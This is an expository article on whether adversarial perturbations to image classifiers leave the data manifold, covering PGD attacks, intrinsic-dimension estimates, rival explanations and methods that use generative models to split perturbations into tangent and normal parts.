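# Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold? Tests that split perturbations into tangent and normal parts

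## Adversarial examples, data manifolds, and tangent and normal directions

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. For example, changing each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice can make a neural network label a horse it had recognised as a ship. Researchers have known about the effect since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One popular explanation is that real images occupy only a thin, curved surface in the space of possible pixel values, called the data manifold, and that adversarial changes push an image off this surface into regions where training never constrained the classifier. To test this, researchers split a change into a part along the surface (the tangent part) and a part perpendicular to it (the normal part), and measure how much of the change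 each part accounts for.

### Attacks, and training against them

An image made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. The change an attacker adds to it is the perturbation, and the budget, ε, is the largest size the perturbation may have, as measured by a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so an L-infinity budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values can change.

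Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This budget lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, about 1.74. That is more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for the same pictures, so results under the two norms are not interchangeable.

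The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves every coordinate a small step α up or down according to the gradient's sign. Then comes the projection: any coordinate that has strayed past the budget goes back to its limit. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

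x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

and the attacker repeats this some tens of times. (The loss goes up, despite the name; the descent is on its negative.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses bunched tightly together, although the perturbations that produced them were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a good reason to trust PGD as a test but falls short of a proof.

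For each batch of training images, adversarial training uses PGD to look for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images, keeping their original labels. Formally, the goal is to find weights that minimize the average, over the data, of the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, their wide network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

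That 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any such measurement is an upper bound, because nobody can search every perturbation within the budget and a better attack may later lower it.

Adversarial examples still fool even the best defended networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. An undefended network on its CIFAR-10 page classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The top-ranked network, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images and reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust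 accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy for a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but the leaderboard does not list it. Another model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but dropped to 73.10% when evaluators adapted an attack to its extra component, so any of these robust accuracies may be a point or two too high. The 98 defended models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard for *VanillaBench* (2026) average 53.44%.

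Scale alone looks like a poor way to make networks robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. People in their small human study also scored only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original label. Strictly, those pictures are not adversarial examples, since the correct answer changed, but the benchmark still counts them as errors of the network.

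### The data manifold and its dimension

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions. The surface of a globe, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify any point on it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, state the manifold hypothesis as the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a lower-dimensional manifold. The input dimension is the number of coordinates in each input, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary.

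Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two informal arguments for the manifold hypothesis for images, while conceding that the hypothesis is controversial. First, every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, such as slightly brighter or higher-contrast versions of it. Second, random pixel values almost never form a meaningful picture, so real images must be confined to a tiny part of pixel space.

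Estimates of how many dimensions that part has depend heavily on who is measuring, and how. Nearest-neighbour methods count the data points within a radius r. On a d-dimensional surface this count grows like r to the power d, so doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. Local PCA (principal component analysis) takes a small neighbourhood of data and counts the directions in which the points spread out appreciably. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) applied both kinds of method to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the noise-removing direction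 points almost straight back at the surface, so these directions, collected around one image, span the space perpendicular to the manifold. The remaining dimensions belong to the manifold.

| Method | MNIST (784 coordinates) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 38 | 9 | Haldar and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours, 5 per point | 13.4 | 27.7 | Haldar and colleagues |
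| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 31.7 | Haldar and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours, 3 to 20 per point | 7 to 13 | 13 to 26 | Pope and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | 66 to 152, by digit | no estimate | Stanczuk and colleagues |

The commonly quoted ranges for intrinsic dimension are about 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. Which dataset has the higher dimension depends on the method. Local PCA gives MNIST four times as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, while nearest-neighbour methods give it about half as many.

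The low estimates in the table are probably too low. Stanczuk and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial images with a true dimension of 100. Nearest-neighbour methods returned between 34 and 40. Local PCA returned 78 on one set and 18 on another, while the diffusion model gave 100 and 98. When Pope and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour method on generated dog pictures with at most 10 dimensions, it came close to the right answer. These results are compatible because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a nearest-neighbour estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, which is feasible at 10 dimensions but not at 100. Even 152 dimensions is a small fraction of 784, though, and under every estimate in the table, most of the input space lies outside the manifold.

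### Splitting a perturbation in two

A smooth k-dimensional manifold looks flat close to any of its points, and the tangent space at a point is the k-dimensional flat space that touches the manifold there. The normal space consists of all directions perpendicular to the tangent space and has the remaining n − k dimensions. Any perturbation δ splits uniquely into a tangent part and a normal part. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space, the tangent part is UUᵀδ, the orthogonal projection of δ onto that space, and the normal part is δ − UUᵀδ. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of δ, which is why experimenters usually report each part's share of the squared length.

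Suppose the data manifold is the circle of radius 1 in the plane, and the input is the point (0.6, 0.8). The unit tangent vector there is (−0.8, 0.6). An attacker adds the perturbation δ = (0.10, 0.05). The dot product of δ with the tangent vector is −0.08 + 0.03 = −0.05, so the tangent part of δ is −0.05 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.04, −0.03). The normal part is the remainder, (0.06, 0.08). Their squared lengths are 0.0025 and 0.0100, so the perturbation is one fifth tangent and four fifths normal by squared length.

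Adding only the tangent part moves the input to (0.64, 0.77), which is 1.00125 from the centre and so slightly outside the circle. A tangent step leaves any curved manifold, by an amount that grows with the step and with the curvature. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* by requiring an in-manifold perturbation to end exactly on the manifold, whatever its direction. The difference hardly matters when the perturbation budget and the curvature are small. For real photographs, the matrix U is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it, typically with a generative model that turns a short code into an image.

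### The chance share

If an experiment found that 96% of an adversarial perturbation is normal to the data manifold, we would need to know the normal share of a perturbation unrelated to the manifold before concluding that attacks leave it.

The chance share is the expected squared length of the tangent part of a random unit vector, with all directions equally likely. It equals k/n for a k-dimensional tangent space in n-dimensional space. The vector's n squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/n. This remains true if the axes are rotated so that the first k span the tangent space. The squared length of the tangent part is then the sum of the first k squared coordinates, which has an expected value of k/n.

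For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. Suppose k is 128, the code length of the image generator that Pope and colleagues used for their dog pictures. A random perturbation then has on average 128/3,072, or 4.2%, of its squared length in the tangent space, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The other 96% or so is in the normal space, and the perturbation is at about 78 degrees to the tangent space, even though no attacker chose its direction. The expected tangent share is also exactly k/n for a perturbation under an L-infinity budget if each coordinate is independently +ε or −ε with equal probability.

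A random perturbation should therefore be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. An adversarial perturbation that was 92% normal would still look overwhelmingly off-manifold, but its 8% tangent share would be about twice that of a random perturbation, so the attack would be biased towards tangent directions.

The baseline is as uncertain as k. On MNIST, an intrinsic dimension of 13 gives a chance share of 1.7%, 38 gives 4.8%, and 152 gives 19.4%. An attack with a 5% tangent share would therefore have three times the chance share, about the chance share, or a quarter of it, depending on which dimension is used. The baseline may also be too low for smooth perturbations. Natural images mostly vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, so a blurry perturbation would probably overlap with the tangent space more than k/n even if it had nothing to do with the classes. The chance share is the right comparison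 for an unstructured perturbation, but only a minimum requirement for any other.

### Two strengths of the off-manifold hypothesis

Saying that adversarial examples leave the data manifold can mean that they lie off the manifold (the location claim) or that the classifier is vulnerable *because* they do (the causal claim). Haldar and colleagues make the causal claim for attacks that a person would not notice, calling the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension the "root cause". They reason that training data fix the classifier's decision boundary only near the data. Elsewhere the boundary is extrapolated, and it may run very close to a training image in some normal direction without causing a training error.

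The claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold is almost uninformative on its own. A manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume in that space, so practically every perturbation leaves it, including harmless random noise. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss at the end points of PGD, and all along the straight lines between them, was considerably higher than at a random point within the same perturbation limit, though that random point is also off the manifold. The damage therefore depends on the direction in which a perturbation leaves the manifold, not on the fact that it leaves, and the claim doesn't specify that direction.

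A large normal share doesn't establish the causal claim either. Consider a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 whose weights point in a random direction w, unrelated to the data. The shortest L2 perturbation that changes its answer runs along w, and with a tangent space of k = 128 dimensions, about 96% of it is normal. Yet the classifier is no more sensitive to a typical normal direction than to a typical tangent one. An attacker confined to the tangent space would have to push about 4.9 times as far, but so would an attacker confined to any 128 dimensions chosen at random. The extra distance comes from having fewer directions available, regardless of where the data lie, so it does not show that the normal directions cause the vulnerability.

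Real networks, unlike random linear classifiers, may well be weaker off the manifold than on it. Showing this requires a comparison or an intervention. One test compares the classifier's sensitivity per dimension in normal and tangent directions. Another confines the attack to the manifold and checks whether the errors disappear at the same perturbation budget. A third trains the classifier to be robust in the normal directions alone, then attacks it without restriction. If small on-manifold perturbations fool the network just as readily, that is evidence against the claim that leaving the manifold causes the errors, even if ordinary attacks land far off it.

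## Rival explanations of adversarial examples and what each predicts

Since 2013, researchers have proposed at least seven explanations of adversarial examples, and only two are mainly about the data manifold. Most of the others still imply something about the tangent and normal parts of a perturbation. The explanations also differ in whether they predict that more training data makes a network more robust, and that an adversarial example made for one network will fool another (transfer).

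### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) offered the first explanation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image almost never hits. Handwritten digits made hardly readable by noise still got the right label 51% of the time, while adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large as that noise reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real numbers almost never hits, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number.

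Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy with rational numbers into a classifier that labels a number by its sign, unless the number is rational, in which case it gives the opposite label. The classifier passes any test on randomly drawn real numbers, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test number. But they point out that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange function.

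*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are too linear rather than too irregular. A linear classifier scores an input x by its dot product with a weight vector w, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is δ = ε · sign(w), which makes every term of the sum positive. If the input has n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, that is 0.0314 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. If the weights are all of similar size, a random perturbation of +ε or −ε per coordinate typically changes the score by only εm√n, about 1.7m, because most of the terms cancel.

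For a network, the loss gradient takes the place of w. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one step along the gradient's sign gave error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved further in this direction, the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

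Tanay and Griffin found the linear argument unconvincing, noting that the score w · x also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. This objection, however, does not address the gap between adversarial and random perturbations. They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise and the right half is black or white depending on the class, so changing the classifier's answer requires changing the true class.

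*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides a more direct check by counting the linear pieces of a network's function along a given line. It found more pieces in the attack direction than in a random direction. Networks are therefore not linear over the distance an attack covers, even if a linear approximation is good enough to find the attack.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

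Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. The decision boundary must cross the data manifold somewhere between the classes, but the data barely constrain the angle at which it crosses.

Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes at a distance of 1 from each. If the boundary is tilted by 80 degrees, so that it almost lies along the axis, it still makes no errors, but its distance from each class falls to cos 80°, or about 0.17. The shortest perturbation across the boundary is perpendicular to it, so 97% of the perturbation's squared length is normal to the data. The other 3% is tangent, far below the 50% expected on average for a random direction in the plane.

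Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary reduces accuracy, but often very little. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data whose variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label assigned to 0.2% of the points.

They attributed the tilt to overfitting. On MNIST 3s and 7s, they trained linear support vector machines with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier simple. The weight vector was about 4 degrees from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 under the strongest penalty, and about 83 degrees away under the weakest. As the penalty weakened, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights moved into directions in which the digits vary little. They never moved into the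 roughly 145 strictly off-manifold directions, in which the digits do not vary at all, because overfitting to a direction requires some variation along it.

The idea that deep networks behave in the same way was only a hypothesis. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) further conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would explain their finding that stronger adversarial training brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the image manifold.

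*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains adversarial examples without assuming overfitting. A classifier can be correct everywhere on a k-dimensional data manifold and still fail just off it. To be robust, it must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has all n dimensions of the input space. The paper emphasises the codimension, n − k, which is the number of directions normal to the manifold. Adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the training images, and in high codimension these balls fill almost none of the tube. For a flat 20-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the paper's formula gives a covered fraction of at most about 10^−20, even when the training points form a grid dense enough for the balls to cover the whole manifold.

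The same paper gives a good argument against blaming codimension alone. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, needs far fewer samples to be correct throughout the tube than a learner that is guaranteed to be correct only inside the balls. For two parallel flat sheets, it needs fewer by a factor of at least 2^(k/2), or about a thousand when k is 20. When the data are dense, the region that takes its label from each training point extends far in the normal directions, where robustness requires it. The normal directions therefore make a classifier vulnerable only if it extrapolates badly along them. The theorem's learner is hypothetical, so whether neural networks extrapolate badly has to be tested empirically.

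Two later accounts are closely related. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that the decision boundary passes very close to the images. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, and they argue that these manifolds are so high-dimensional that every image is near one.

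### Errors in random noise

For Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adversarial examples are no surprise once a network makes any errors in random noise. Take a linear classifier that errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

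d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√n, which for CIFAR-10 is 5.54. An error rate of one in a hundred at that distance implies an error 24 times closer, because only the small component of the noise that points at the boundary matters.

For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, PGD found an error in neural networks at roughly the distance that the linear formula predicts. Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem showing that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a similar bound for an artificial dataset of concentric spheres.) The theorem covers only noisy images, so clean images could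 in principle be further from any error. One adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, becoming more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

This explanation also does not account for why networks make errors on noisy inputs. Random noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold, so poor extrapolation off the manifold is an obvious possible cause.

### Training on the wrong labels

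Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that perturbations change patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

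In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary network and then gave each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, for example). They perturbed each image slightly so that the network would classify it as the target, and labelled it with the target. To a person, the images looked normal but the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

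| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the dataset groups photographs into nine kinds of animal, and 118 of its 203 underlying categories are dogs.

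The version with the fixed rule is more convincing. A network that relied on what people see would learn that dog shapes mean "cat", get every clean dog wrong, and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations towards "cat" that clean photographs of cats also contain. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned to recognise those quirks, which are no use on clean photographs. With random labels, the second network could also gain a little accuracy from visible evidence, because a perturbation can add some for the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

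The experiment shows that some perturbations carry real information about the classes, but not that all do. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning errors specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist.

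If the manifold is flat, a linear non-robust feature can't point in a purely normal direction, because it would have the same value on every image and predict nothing. The data must vary along a useful feature, but the variation can be small. Suppose the two classes average −1 and +1 in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and −0.01 and +0.01 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each coordinate alone is enough to identify the class 84% of the time. To move an image from one class average to the other, an attacker has to change the first coordinate by 2 but the second by only 0.02.

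In Tanay and Griffin's account, the decision boundary also tilts along low-variance directions. The explanations differ on whether the information in those directions is genuine or an accident of the training sample. The wrong-label experiment suggests that it is genuine, since an overfitted tilt would not help a new network classify clean test images.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the share of a perturbation of these features that lies tangent to the data manifold should be well above chance.

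### Superposition

In the newest of the seven explanations, adversarial examples result from superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at a time, and the network learns to suppress the small interference that results. An attacker can change many features at once, each by a negligible amount, so that their interference adds up on the feature the attacker is targeting.

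Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the superposition explanation on toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable as it increased. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence for ResNet18, an image classifier, was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, tools for separating superposed features, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so its causal role there is unproven. To explain the wrong-label experiment, Gorton and Lewis suppose that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features.

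### Evidence on transfer

Szegedy and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the pockets explanation. On MNIST, perturbations made for a linear classifier fooled two small neural networks on 36% and 27% of images, while random noise of the same average size fooled neither. Perturbations made for one of these networks also fooled the other, on 20% of images in one direction and 7% in the other. One heavily regularised linear model misclassified 21 to 25% of the images made for the neural networks, but it also misclassified 21% of clean training images, so its errors are weak evidence of transfer. Perturbations also transferred to networks trained on a separate half of the data, which overfitting to one sample can't easily explain.

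Goodfellow and colleagues found much stronger transfer with a budget of 0.25. When they attacked one member of an ensemble of twelve networks, the ensemble's error rate rose to 87.9%, compared with 91.1% when they attacked all twelve together. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier.

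Ilyas and colleagues instead think the networks share non-robust features. They made their fixed-rule dataset with a ResNet-50 network and trained five architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the dataset. Nakkiran's examples also fit this explanation, since they don't transfer between networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images.

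The large number of normal directions does not by itself explain transfer, because two networks could extrapolate badly in different directions. The off-manifold hypothesis can explain transfer only if networks extrapolate alike. One could test this by removing the normal part of a perturbation and scaling the tangent part up to the original perturbation's size. Transfer should survive if it depends on shared features along which the data vary, but mostly disappear if it depends on shared extrapolation.

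### Predictions and compatibility

Few of these papers discuss tangent and normal parts explicitly, so many of the entries below are inferences from the proposed mechanism.

| Explanation | Tangent and normal parts | More clean training data | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-probability pockets | No preferred direction, so about the chance share | Little help | Weak |
| Local linearity | Along the gradient, wherever that points | Little help | Strong, often to the same wrong class |
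| Boundary tilting | Mostly along low-variance directions | Helps, if overfitting causes the tilt | Weaker between networks trained on different data |
| High codimension | Mostly normal | Helps only in enormous amounts | No prediction |
| Errors in noise | No preferred direction | Helps only if errors in noise fall | No prediction |
| Non-robust features | Some tangent part, possibly along low-variance directions | Little help, since the features really are predictive | Strong |
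| Superposition | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Strong if networks arrange their features alike |

The pockets explanation fits badly with almost all the others, but the remaining six are largely compatible. Linearity and errors in noise describe the same nearly flat boundary, high codimension leaves room for that boundary to run close to the data, and superposition could be how a network comes to depend on non-robust features. The six conflict mainly over whether a boundary follows low-variance directions because of overfitting or because those directions contain genuine features.

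Splitting a perturbation into tangent and normal parts may not settle that conflict. A direction in which images vary by a hundredth of the usual amount strictly belongs to the manifold, but a generative model with few latent dimensions will probably leave it out. The measured normal part would then include non-robust features, so a large normal share would fit both the off-manifold hypothesis and the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues.

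## How an autoencoder, VAE or GAN supplies tangent and normal directions

A generative model can stand in for the unknown data manifold because its decoder g turns a code z of k numbers into an image of n numbers. As z varies, the images g(z) form a surface of at most k dimensions in pixel space. A perturbation's tangent share, measured against this surface, applies to the data manifold only as far as the surface matches the manifold.

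### Learning a surface and finding an image's place on it

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image x into a code in one pass and a decoder that expands the code into an image x′. Training minimises the average squared distance between x and x′. The decoder may output nonsense for codes far from those of the training images, because training does not control its output there. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* points out that if the decoder uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, its surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The tangent space is then exact everywhere except at the creases.

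A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has the same two parts, but its encoder outputs a distribution over codes (a mean and a spread for each coordinate) instead of a single code. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the image from a code drawn at random from this distribution, while a penalty pulls the distributions for all images towards one standard normal distribution. Nearby codes therefore tend to decode to similar images, and a random code from the standard normal distribution usually decodes to a plausible new image. The mean is normally used as the image's code. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a VAE to create a dataset whose manifold is known. They generated new handwritten digits from random codes, had another network label them, and trained a classifier on them. Every digit in this dataset lies exactly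 on a 10-dimensional surface in 1,024-dimensional space, and the decoder gives the surface's tangent space.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to turn random codes into images that a second network, trained alongside it, mistakes for real ones. Training never requires the generator to reproduce a particular image. The generator can serve as a decoder, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code z of a photograph x takes a search. The search starts from a random code and uses gradient descent on z to reduce the squared distance between the generator's output g(z) and x. It is repeated from other starting codes because it can get stuck. If it finds the output nearest to x, the difference x − g(z) is perpendicular to the surface of generator outputs at that point. An encoder's code doesn't guarantee this, but it is a good starting point for the same search.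 GANs can also fail to generate whole kinds of image, and then no code gives an output close to a photograph of that kind.

### From the decoder to a split

The Jacobian J of the decoder at a code z is a matrix with n rows and k columns. Column i records how fast each pixel value changes as the i-th code coordinate increases. For a small change η in the code, *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) uses the approximation

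g(z + η) − g(z) ≈ Jη

so every small movement along the surface is a combination of the columns of J. The span of the columns is therefore the tangent space, provided that no column is a combination of the others. This condition, full column rank, also appears in Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, a study of attacks that reconstruct a classifier's training images.

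To split a perturbation δ, we need the combination Jη that comes closest to it. The remainder δ − Jη must then be perpendicular to every column, which means that Jᵀ(δ − Jη) = 0. Solving for η gives (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀδ, and multiplying by J gives the tangent part:

Pδ = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀδ

The normal part is δ − Pδ.

For example, the decoder g(z) = (cos z, sin z, 0) has a single code coordinate and traces a unit circle in three-dimensional space. At z = 0 the input is (1, 0, 0) and J is the column (0, 1, 0). An attacker adds δ = (0.03, 0.04, 0.12), which has length 0.13. Since JᵀJ = 1, P keeps the middle coordinate and sets the others to zero. The tangent part is (0, 0.04, 0), with length 0.04, and the normal part is (0.03, 0, 0.12), with length about 0.124. The tangent share of the squared length is 0.0016/0.0169, or 9.5%. A random direction in three dimensions would have an average tangent share of 33%,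 so this perturbation favours the normal directions.

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ is needed because, as Peng and colleagues note, JJᵀ is an orthogonal projection only if the columns of J are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose the decoder were g(z) = (cos 2z, sin 2z, 0), which traces the same circle twice as fast. J would then be (0, 2, 0), and JJᵀδ would give a tangent part of length 0.16, longer than δ itself. Including the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ = 1/4 gives the correct length, 0.04.

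Papers also report the result using different ratios. Bordt and colleagues divide the length of the tangent part by the length of the whole vector, without squaring, and compare the ratio with √(k/n). The *Dimpled Manifold* paper uses the inverse ratio and compares it with √(n/k). The circle example gives 0.31 for the first ratio, against a chance level of 0.58, and 3.25 for the second, against 1.73. Reading 0.31 as the tangent part's share of squared length would overstate that share about threefold.

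### Computing the projection

Automatic differentiation, which already supplies gradients for training, can compute J exactly. Finite differences appear to need less computation. This method adds a small number h to one code coordinate, decodes the result, subtracts the original output, and repeats the process for all k coordinates. The *Dimpled Manifold* paper builds its tangent spaces this way, with codes of 16 numbers for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

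On a curved surface, a one-sided difference points along a chord instead of the tangent. With h = 0.1, the chord of the circle is tilted from the tangent by 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, and the tangent share in the example falls from 9.5% to 8.7%. Taking a step in each direction and subtracting one decoded point from the other removes this error on a circle and most of it on other surfaces. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, decode several points along each code coordinate and keep the direction in which the decoded images spread out most. This has a similar effect if the points lie evenly on both sides.

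Singular value decomposition of J is usually a better way to get P than the formula. It writes J as UΣVᵀ, where the first k columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space. If Uₖ holds these columns, then P = UₖUₖᵀ. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, give how far the image moves per unit of movement in each of k perpendicular code directions. A value near zero means the decoder barely uses the corresponding code direction.

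Storage becomes a problem before computation does. For CIFAR-10, P has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or 9.4 million numbers per image. Yi and colleagues instead store two thin matrices, which together hold 0.8 million numbers when k = 128. Storing only Uₖ would take half that. Even with thin matrices, Peng and colleagues used about 30 gigabytes for some 2,700 small face images, which is partly why they limited that experiment to 100 of their 1,000 classes.

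### Estimating the tangent space without a generative model

Local PCA, which is also used to estimate intrinsic dimension, finds tangent directions directly from a set of images. It fits a flat subspace to each image and its neighbours and uses that as the tangent space, whereas PCA of the whole dataset fits one flat subspace and ignores curvature. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, used local PCA on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They found the CIFAR-10 images too sparse for this, since a photograph's nearest neighbour usually shows a different scene. They used an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

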